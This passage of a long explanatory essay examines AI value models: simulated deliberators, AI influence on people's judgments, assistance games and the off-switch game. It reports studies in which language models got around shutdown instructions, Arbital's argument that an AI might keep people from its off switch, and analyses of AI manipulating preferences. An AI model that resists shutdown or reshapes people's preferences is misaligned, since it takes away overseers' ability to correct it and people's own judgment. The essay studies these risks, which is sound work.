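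Mazeika and colleagues also told the simulated Democrats not to assume far-left views and the simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones. Both instructions would tend to push votes to the right, so the wording of the prompt may explain part of the trained model's shift away from the left-leaning position where most language models cluster. The 90.6% measures agreement with these simulated citizens, so it provides no evidence about what living Americans would choose, with or without a discussion.

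### Groups of models and groups of people

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to his death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the action was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds before each copy rated the action privately.

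Discussion made the models more willing to accept direct, personal harm for the sake of a larger number of people. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high after a discussion as when the models worked alone. All six models showed the effect, although GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several.

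Human groups shift in the same direction. Psychologists have suggested that being in a group makes such choices less stressful, or that people who feel connected to each other agree more readily to sacrifice one person for many. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marta Rokosz and others that separated three possible causes. Groups in the experiment paid more attention to consequences, but they cared no less about moral rules and were no more inclined to act for the sake of acting.

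The reasons varied by model. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favorable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes. A simulation that reaches the same answer as people for different reasons may answer a new question differently. Suppose a pipeline would supply the reservoir town nearly as well as flooding the valley. A human group that had become more attentive to consequences might spare the forty residents' homes, while a simulated group that had merely become more willing to break rules might not.

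Jang and colleagues tested whether simulated participants respond to one another. They put simulated Korean citizens in groups of six, three on each side of a policy question, and had them debate for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed sides. The researchers then repeated the exercise with each participant seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models they tested, the groups' final positions were nearly the same as before, which suggests that the participants didn't need one another's arguments to change sides.

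There was little sign of this in the transcripts. Two other language models graded the discussions on qualities such as justification and respect, and discussions in which nobody changed sides scored about as well as those in which nearly half the participants did.

South Korea also held a real deliberative poll in 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues used that poll's first survey to create 498 simulated participants with each language model. The simulated participants received short summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side, for the real panel and the two models that began with the most support.

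| | First survey | After reading the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

With all six models, the simulated panel ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel favored resuming it. The models could state the real result when the researchers asked them directly, but their simulated panels did not reach it. The simulated citizens also gave less weight to an argument when told that another participant had made it. When the researchers presented the same argument as something the simulated citizen had said earlier, 81% to 93% switched sides.

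The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each stand-in had only five facts about its person, besides any answer it was given, while the real panel spent three days with experts and moderators. The real panel's total also stayed steady, but many people could have changed their minds in opposite directions. For now, Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments for people to consider.

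### The same deliberator run twice

Even with better simulation, the outcome of deliberation could depend on the order in which arguments are heard. Suppose an accurate emulation of a resident named Nadia starts out undecided about the reservoir. She will hear one argument for flooding and one against, and she would find them equally strong if she heard each alone. But once she leans toward a side, she gives arguments against it half their normal weight, so she will end up favoring whichever side she hears first.

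An argument for flooding counts as +2 and an argument against it as −2. If Nadia hears about the water shortage first, she moves to +2. The valley families' case then counts for only −1, because she sees losing their homes as something the town can compensate them for, and she ends at +1, in favor. If she hears the families first, she moves to −2. The water shortage then counts for only +1, because she takes it as a reason to look for water elsewhere, and she ends at −1, opposed.

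Both runs begin with the same person and give her the same information. A perfect emulation will reproduce both correctly, so the council can't use accuracy to determine which conclusion is Nadia's considered judgment. The council could treat her discounting as a bias and remove it, but then she would end at zero and stay undecided. It could run every order and accept the majority conclusion, but ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and somebody would have to decide that a majority of runs is the right rule.

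Longer deliberations offer more opportunities for this kind of divergence. A reader of Christiano's summary noted that the simulated person's first decisions about his surroundings could affect all his later ones. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, a LessWrong discussion of another design, a commenter argued that people's basic norms leave their moral views largely open, and that their environment and competition for status do much to shape those views. If so, whoever designs a simulated environment would also shape the conclusions reached in it. Whether a person's idealized values are definite enough to survive such differences is a further philosophical question.

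Agreement between runs wouldn't necessarily be reassuring either. Jang and colleagues started some rooms unanimous on one side, some unanimous on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the rooms ended close together wherever they had started. But on five of the seven, real public opinion lay outside the range of their endpoints. The runs may have agreed because the model was biased toward one answer.

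### The fidelity dilemma

Anyone who wants to replace living people with simulated deliberators has to decide how closely the simulations should resemble them. A crude simulation of Nadia is weak evidence of what she would conclude, because it may leave out whatever would have changed her mind. A perfect simulation would have her memories, follow arguments as she does and insist that it was thinking, so it might be a person. In that case, the town would still be relying on the judgment of a human, though one running on a computer.

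A defender of crude simulations can reply that a model doesn't need to copy everything. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will stand without modeling the color of its paint. If simulations correctly predicted the results of many real deliberations, the town would have some reason to trust them on deliberations that never took place. The Korean poll is a test of this kind, and current models failed it. Models that passed would deserve some trust when they predict what people conclude after three days of deliberation. Trusting their predictions about a thousand years of deliberation would be a much bigger step, since no living person could check them.

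One reply to the worry about perfect simulations is that an emulation might reason exactly as Nadia does and feel nothing. Some philosophers think that consciousness depends on living tissue, while others think that any system that processes information as a brain does has the same experiences. No accepted test can settle which view is right, so a town that relied on this reply would be taking a risk with someone else's life.

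Another reply is that a predictor can reach the right answer without reproducing Nadia's thoughts. A programmer doesn't have to run a name-sorting program to know that it will put Adams before Baker. Christiano's proposal relies on such shortcuts. They avoid the risk of creating a person, but one reader of his summary warned that an AI might in practice have to run the simulation to learn its result. Shortcuts should work well when the answer is obvious, as with whether Nadia would approve of torture, and worst when her conclusion depends on small details of her thinking, which is when people most want to deliberate.

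One could also accept that perfect emulations are people and see nothing wrong with relying on them. Living people might then be redundant in one sense, since the emulations could do their thinking. But the emulations would be new members of the civilization, with interests of their own, so human judgment would still be needed, even if emulations were the ones exercising it.

Brain emulation is a long way from making this choice necessary. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, that makes a simulated body walk and groom itself. The model cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and a deliberator would need them to keep track of an argument. In September, Google and the research institute HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, described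 in Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many.

Hobbyists soon had the virtual fly playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replied that nobody had uploaded a fly, that the virtual brains were not conscious, and that most of the demonstrations he could examine lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. A wiring map doesn't show how a brain behaves from moment to moment. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method can yet record every individual signal from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any species.

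### Whether a copy can consent for the original

Suppose the technology did exist, and a town council wanted to flood a valley for a reservoir. While Tomas, who lives in the valley, is asleep, the council makes an emulation of him. The emulation spends a simulated year studying the plan, decides that the town's need is greater than his own, and agrees to the flooding. In the morning the council tells Tomas that he has consented to losing his house.

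The council could argue that people have to honor agreements their earlier selves made, even after they change their minds. The copy has all of Tomas's memories up to the scan, so he may be more like Tomas is now than Tomas himself was ten years ago. But a man who signs a lease goes on to live under it, whereas the copy never becomes Tomas. The two began to diverge at the moment of the scan, and Tomas will have to move out without having heard the arguments the copy heard.

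The copy's decision is still good evidence of what Tomas might conclude after a year of study, so it can fill the informing role. If the question had no best answer beforehand, the copy may have settled it for himself, but Tomas could settle it differently. The authorizing role is the hardest for the copy to fill. Tomas could have agreed before the scan to accept whatever his copy decided, as people give a relative power of attorney. The copy would then have authority over the house, but that authority would come from Tomas's endorsement of the arrangement. The copy could also explain his reasons and ask Tomas to agree, but then the council would again be relying on Tomas's answer.

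Copies may also have interests that conflict with those of the originals. One reader of Christiano's summary observed that if people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might direct the AI to serve them instead of the biological humans. Another worried that the copies could outvote the originals. If a town ran 100 copies of each of its 1,000 residents and gave everyone a vote, the copies would outnumber the residents by 100 to one. Giving the copies no vote would avoid this but leave them without a say, even though the town relied on their judgment because they think like people.

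### Running, pausing and deleting deliberators

If emulations can have experiences, deliberation by emulation could cause a great deal of suffering. Giving each of the town's 1,000 adults one simulated year would create 1,000 years of experience for a single decision. Repeating this 100 times to see how much the order of the arguments matters would create 100,000 years. Many of those years might be pleasant, but some of the deliberators could be lonely or distressed, and the town would be responsible for them.

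The council would then have to decide what to do with the 100,000 emulations that had finished their work on the town's water supply. If deleting one is like killing a person, deleting them all would be an atrocity. Pausing them seems milder, because a paused emulation feels nothing and could wake up later, but a permanent pause is hard to tell apart from deletion. Letting them all continue would give the town a second population a hundred times as large as its first.

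These choices could also affect the answers. A reader of Christiano's summary pointed out that a simulated person who knew he would be shut off after answering might think mostly about his death. He would also have a reason to delay answering. The council could hide the plan from him, but then it would be relying on the judgment of someone it had deceived. A resident might agree to this before the scan, and her copy would remember agreeing, but the copy could change her mind after a week and would need a way to leave.

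Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. The center said the kind of solution it was working on was no substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect and what they value. AI could be part of that process, but people should decide when and how to involve it, rather than accept whatever effects it has on their values because they fear falling behind competitors. In the reservoir town, the residents might ask an AI to collect the best arguments on each side, then spend the year considering those arguments themselves.

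## How AI changes the judgments it predicts

If the residents of the reservoir town ask an AI to collect arguments, the AI may change the opinions it was supposed to predict. The experiments on stand-ins mostly avoided this problem because participants answered without seeing predictions of their answers. A person's answers are a less reliable standard for judging a model when she knows the model has predicted them, discusses her decisions with it, or relies on it to remember what she said.

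### Knowing that a prediction exists

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people choose differently when they believe an AI has predicted their choice. Box A held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice. If it had predicted that they would take only Box B, that box held three dollars, and if it had predicted that they would take both, Box B was empty. Participants did not learn the prediction until they had chosen. The design comes from Newcomb's paradox, a problem in decision theory.

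Since nothing a participant does can change what is in Box B, taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone. But people who think the AI can foresee their choice may expect three dollars if they take only Box B and an empty box if they take both. In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined what was in Box B. In a second study of 601 people, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI, compared with 15% without it. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39.

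No AI had predicted anything, so these participants gave up a dollar for no benefit. Naito and Shirado put the average loss at 10.7% to 42.9% of earnings, depending on whether participants could have earned four dollars or one. Participants guessed that the AI was right about 62% of the time. Even if they treated their choice as a sign of what it had predicted, that accuracy is too low to justify taking only Box B, which would be worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 on average, while both boxes would be worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. Box B alone is the better bet only above 67% accuracy. With a superintelligence that was always right, Box B alone would be worth three dollars and both boxes one dollar, so a real predictor might affect people's choices more than this imaginary one did.

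Human predictors have a similar influence. In a third study, participants read about situations such as a job interview. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6% of cases with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

In Naito and Shirado's last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. The AI always predicted that one group would take both boxes and that the other would take only Box B. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people in the first group increasingly took both boxes. They had good reason to, since Box B was empty every time. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

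A forecast can also fulfil itself when no money is attached to it. Suppose the AI publishes its forecast a week before the reservoir vote. Whatever the forecast, 470 residents will vote for flooding the valley and 450 against. The other 80 want the argument to end and will back whichever side they expect to win. If the AI forecasts 550 to 450 for flooding, the 80 will join the supporters, and if it forecasts 530 to 470 against, they will join the opponents. Either forecast would turn out exactly right, so an AI designed only to be accurate has no basis for choosing between them, even though its choice determines whether the valley is flooded.

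### Conversations that shift moral judgment

An AI can also change people's judgments by arguing with them. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. Harming someone produced a better overall result in only half of the dilemmas. By comparing the two halves, the researchers could score separately how much each person cared about avoiding harm and about outcomes.

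| Group and score | Before | After the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based AI: concern for rules | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Outcome-based AI: concern for outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each group moved by about one standard deviation, a large shift, and roughly three-quarters of the shift remained two weeks later. Neither group changed significantly on the other score. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had adopted the AI's principles as their own. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

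The second experiment looked for political effects. After going through the dilemmas alone or with one of the AIs, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies and said how likely they were to vote for each. The AIs were not set up to discuss or promote any policy. The rule-based AI made people more concerned about rules, and the researchers estimate that this lowered their intention to vote for each policy by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies included both abortion rights and the death penalty, so the shift was not simply to the left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules prefer to leave things as they are. The outcome-based AI had no significant effect of this kind for any policy.

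These were stated intentions about imaginary proposals, not real votes. Still, if the effect carries over, an AI could reduce support for flooding the valley just by discussing other moral questions with residents, even if it never mentioned the reservoir and didn't intend to influence the vote.

### Choice blindness

People may also fail to object when someone misreports their judgments to them. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. In the rest, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers called choice blindness.

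Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a paper survey on which a glued slip came off as they turned the page, reversing the meaning of two statements they had already rated. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that governments should be permitted to do so. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. Even when people had given the most extreme rating, they missed the change about a third of the time.

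*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the test with a task that AI companies use to teach models what people prefer. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers, and the next page sometimes showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. An AI trained on such judgments could therefore learn preferences that people had merely gone along with.

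Some of these people probably noticed and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped photographs on a computer screen and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, participants reported 56% of the swaps immediately and identified others afterwards, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten participants who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people know their own choices better than earlier studies suggested.

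How often people correct false feedback also depends on the method. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants given false feedback about their political opinions corrected 12% of the changes in one experiment and 41% in another. The paper suggests that people were less suspicious in the first because it used a magic trick to alter a paper survey, which people don't expect to change. False feedback can also change later preferences, but in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, the effect lasted minutes rather than days.

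Either explanation is a problem for a town that lets an AI keep the record of its residents' opinions. If the AI wrongly tells a resident that she supported flooding last month, she may believe it, or she may notice the error and not correct it, so her agreement is weak evidence that the record is right.

### Approval for almost anything

A superintelligence might be able to talk most people into approving almost any proposal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could work out which arguments would persuade them. Over time, it could shift their preferences toward what suits the model or its owner. The paper calls this "preference laundering" because the new preferences look like the person's own.

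If an AI can persuade people to approve almost any proposal, their approval is no longer evidence that a proposal is good. Suppose a town's residents approve 80% of the proposals that would serve the town well and 20% of those that would not. A yes vote then multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by four (80/20). If an AI campaign raises both figures to 99%, a yes vote does not change the odds.

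Present systems show a mild form of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ways they could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it. One said "it wasn't me".

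Someone who wants to replace voting could argue from this that the town should act on what residents would have said if nobody had influenced them, rather than on what they say after talking to the AI. An accurate value model could predict those uninfluenced views, which a ballot held after the campaign could not reveal. But an AI willing to manipulate a vote might also lie about its forecast, and if the town has good reason to trust the forecast, it may also be able to trust the AI to stay out of the campaign. A forecast of residents' uninfluenced views could still be useful when nobody intended the influence, as in the conversations about dilemmas. But people never form opinions free of all influence, so somebody would have to decide which influences to remove.

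### Conditions for an endorsement to count

The usual reply is that manipulated approval lacks authority because of how it was obtained. A signature extracted by threats doesn't bind the signer, but that doesn't make signatures worthless. On this view, a superintelligence that could get anyone to say yes would show only that the town needs rules about how an AI may seek approval.

One condition is that the person has accurate information. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an AI leads her to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species, her support rests on a false belief. A second condition is that she isn't manipulated. She might have the facts right but give in to pressure to put economic needs above the environment, against her own values. A third is that her action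 expresses her judgment. It wouldn't if an AI wrote her public comment and got her position wrong.

She also needs a real chance to refuse. If the AI keeps returning with new arguments until she says yes, or the council floods the valley whatever she says, her approval adds little. Heidari and Mohseni likewise demand that people keep real authority to reject proposals.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose three limits on how an AI may change people over time. The AI should not set a person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments, it should not shift their preferences beyond a certain bound, and the person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back on it. This last test would catch a purchase that someone regrets the next day, but not manipulation so thorough that the person ends up grateful for it. Preventing that kind of manipulation therefore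 depends largely on the limit on how far the AI can shift preferences.

Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. An AI may change many residents' votes by telling them about the families in the valley, or by using the same facts to frighten them. Counting the changed votes and checking the facts would not show whether the AI respected the residents' judgment.

### Preferences the AI can change

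Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why better predictions cannot remove this difficulty. In their model, the AI's actions can change a person's reward function, which represents what the person wants. They assume the AI knows every reward function the person might come to have and how its actions would produce each one.

In the main example, an AI can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The original Bob rates each period of being left alone at +10 and each period of exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI acts twice, the better policy depends on whether the original Bob or the conspiracy theorist rates the results.

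| Who scores the two periods | AI shows him conspiracy theories twice | AI leaves him alone twice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | −100 − 100 = −200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Bob as he is in each period | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 = 200 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

If the AI is judged by Bob's final opinion, it should convert him, and he will sincerely approve. Scoring each period by his preferences at that time favors leaving him alone, but only because the example has just two periods. With a third, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30.

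Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a second story, in which an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman named Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energized she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would side with the later Diana but the earlier Bob. Because the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only the numbers can give both answers. Always giving the first self the final say would mean siding against the later Diana, and it can also trap people in views they would have had good reason to abandon.

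Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the AI and find flaws in all of them. Some encourage the AI to change people in ways they might reasonably object to. One of the most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. The original Bob and the tired Diana would each veto the AI's action, so it would do nothing in either case.

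People can also have preferences about how their own preferences should change, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should represent these directly. In January, before the reservoir campaign begins, residents could agree that the AI may answer questions and present both sides, but may not tailor its arguments to anyone's fears or continue after being asked to stop. They could then judge a vote in June partly by whether the AI had followed these rules. The rules would still place some constraint on residents in June, who may by then have heard a good argument for changing them.

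## Formal models of when an AI should still ask

The rules that residents might agree on in January would restrict the AI from outside. Some researchers have looked for a design that needs fewer such rules because the AI would consult people to achieve its own goal. Their main idea is to give the AI the goal of satisfying people's preferences but leave it uncertain what those preferences are.

### Assistance games

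An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows what the goal is. In the standard definition, from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, each player's actions, and hidden parameters that describe the goal. Both players know the initial probability of each possible goal. Because they share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the AI gains by learning, even though nobody has told them to. For example, a kitchen robot that sees someone take out flour and eggs might fetch milk, which she needs for either cake or pancakes, and wait to see which pan she picks up.

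Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) used an environment with about 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Finding the best strategy is still hard. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes earlier algorithms as succeeding in tests but not being guaranteed to play optimally.

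### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses an assistance game to study whether an AI would let people turn it off. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it usually can't achieve the goal while it is off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) cites experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes got around an instruction to shut down so that they could finish a task.

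In the game, the AI is considering one action and moves first. It can act immediately, which might involve disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or defer by telling the person its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or turn the AI off. The action is worth *U* to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows *U*, but the AI has only probabilities for its possible values.

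| The AI's move | If she would allow the action | If she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Ask and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative, so asking secures the benefit of a good action and avoids the harm of a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI facing such a person never does worse, on average, by asking. It does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good. They compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

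### How confidence and human error change the answer

Suppose an AI controls the gates of the dam above the reservoir town, and the town can answer the AI's questions as if it were a single person. Closing the gates is worth 10 to the town with probability *p* and −20 otherwise, while leaving them open is worth 0. If the AI closes the gates without asking, the expected value is 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20. If it asks and the town never errs, the expected value is 10*p*, because the town refuses whenever closing the gates would be harmful.

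Now suppose the town gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. It allows a good action with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.05, so asking is worth 9.5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10.5*p* − 1.

| *p* | Act | Ask, no errors | Ask, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the town never errs, asking is better whenever the AI is less than certain, although the advantage shrinks from 8 points at *p* = 0.6 to 0.2 points at *p* = 0.99. At certainty, the two options are equally good.

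With a 5% error rate, the AI stops asking when *p* rises above about 0.974, where 30*p* − 20 equals 10.5*p* − 1. Above that point, a wrong refusal by the town is a bigger risk than a wrong action by the AI. The threshold is lower if the town is less reliable, falling to about 0.889 at a 20% error rate. Survey participants changed their answers within two weeks roughly 20% of the time, although not every changed answer is a mistake.

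Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an AI should sometimes refuse to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a superintelligence might regard all of humanity as something like the toddler. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if an AI is certain about what a person wants, and the person sometimes errs, deferring is never its best option.

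Some of the errors might come from the way the AI asks. Benavoli and colleagues show that a fully rational person can look unreliable if she has to choose between options she can't rank. A resident who cares about both the valley and the water supply might pick one today and the other next week, and the AI would treat this as noise. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that the options are incomparable. In their model, this restores the original result that an AI facing a rational person never has a clearly better option than deferring.

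### Facts that only one side knows

Even an AI that knows exactly what a person values may lack a fact about the world that the person knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies versions of the off-switch game in which each player sees only part of the situation. In one version, a woman wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its deletion code was written for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely.

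| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| She has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she can't tell from its request which code it has. Her best policy is then to refuse if she has the old system and agree if she has the new one, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the AI asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, since the old code can at worst fail harmlessly. This raises the average to 1.75. So an AI can have a reason to act without asking even when the person makes no mistakes.

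Garber and colleagues also prove that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can make the decision alone without any loss. The AI can therefore always defer to a better-informed person, as in the original game, but never needs to defer when it is the better-informed player. A superintelligence with a perfect value model and good sensors would be the better-informed player on most questions.

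### Neth's argument that deference is not guaranteed

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines three assumptions behind the original theorem. The first is that the AI maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The second is that the AI is certain it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. The third is that it has perfect access to the person's preferences when she answers. Neth argues that real AI systems may not satisfy any of these assumptions.

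Designers might want a cautious AI that gives extra weight to the worst case, rather than one that maximizes expected utility. But the worst case when gathering evidence is that the evidence misleads, so a cautious AI may sometimes choose not to gather it. Exact conditionalization also takes too much computation for many large problems. An AI that understood its own limits would allow for some chance that it will update wrongly, which might give it a reason to turn down free information.

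Neth's case against perfect access uses an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she will approve 90% of the time, and an approved booking will be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. This small advantage disappears if more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, which could happen because Alice is being polite or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her.

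Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice if it could ignore her answer. At an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whether she said yes or no. Neth uses this example to distinguish learning from deferring. The theorem about free information gives an AI a reason to hear what people think, but deferring means giving up the option of overruling them.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule an answer that is probably a mistake if Rob's starting beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But researchers proposed uncertainty as a safeguard because they doubted that anyone could write down human preferences correctly, and writing down the right starting beliefs about those preferences may be just as hard. The stakes could also be much higher than a hotel bill. In an example Neth borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an AI considers a plan to stop climate change that would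 permanently turn the sky orange.

### Fully updated deference

Even if none of these problems arises at first, an AI that keeps learning may eventually have nothing left to learn from people. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the AI would then have no reason to defer, and that an AI able to foresee this might resist being turned off long before then.

In Arbital's example, an AI is unsure which of three goals is right. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal is one of the other two. Suppose that achieving the right goal is worth 100 if the AI does it and 60 if people do it without the AI, and that a compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 50. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right,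 and then pursue that goal. This is worth nearly 100, so the AI has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

Arbital accepts that this is harmless if the AI learns correctly, because nobody would have a good reason to turn it off. If designers knew how to give an AI starting beliefs that would reliably lead it to people's true values, they could let it learn and then act freely. The worry is that they don't know how, and that an AI with the wrong starting beliefs would become confident in the wrong answer.

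Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It will ask which color they prefer, but never whether they want paperclips.

Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied on the same blog that an AI could end up certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He also argued that small errors would be tolerable. If the AI's goal differed from the true one by 0.1%, and people therefore got 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop consulting people once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, even if it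 is still uncertain. It will then pursue the average of the goals it still considers possible, and he expects that average to be far from what people value.

The blog's author concluded that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Several formal results show how this could happen. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) works through cases in which a programming mistake reverses a sign in the AI's representation of the reward, giving the AI a reason to ignore or prevent a shutdown. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a slight confusion between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means leads to severe misalignment. An AI that saw a town build dams might conclude that the town valued dams for their own sake, when the town wanted them only for water.

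Sometimes the mistake is in how the AI interprets people's actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants requires a block to the side, while the other shape allows a block either to the side or on top. If the robot initially assigns a 30% probability to the right shape, seeing her place a block to the side raises it only to about 46%, and the robot then adds a block that completes the wrong shape. It also completes the wrong shape if she places her block on top, so she cannot correct it with either move.

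This robot assumes that she chooses moves as if she were building alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get better results by having it assume that she chooses moves partly to inform it. A block to the side then becomes a clear signal, because someone who wanted the other shape would have placed it on top. In the kind of game they study, one such move is enough to remove the robot's uncertainty. But this works only for goals the robot already considers possible, so it wouldn't help with the paperclips.

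### Values that behavior cannot identify

A model that predicts people's behavior perfectly can still be wrong about their values, because different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behavior.

Suppose Martin would refuse any offer below $500,000 for his house but would pay no more than $250,000 for an identical empty house next door. An AI that predicts both prices correctly could explain them in two ways.

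| | Attachment | Bias |
|---|---|---|
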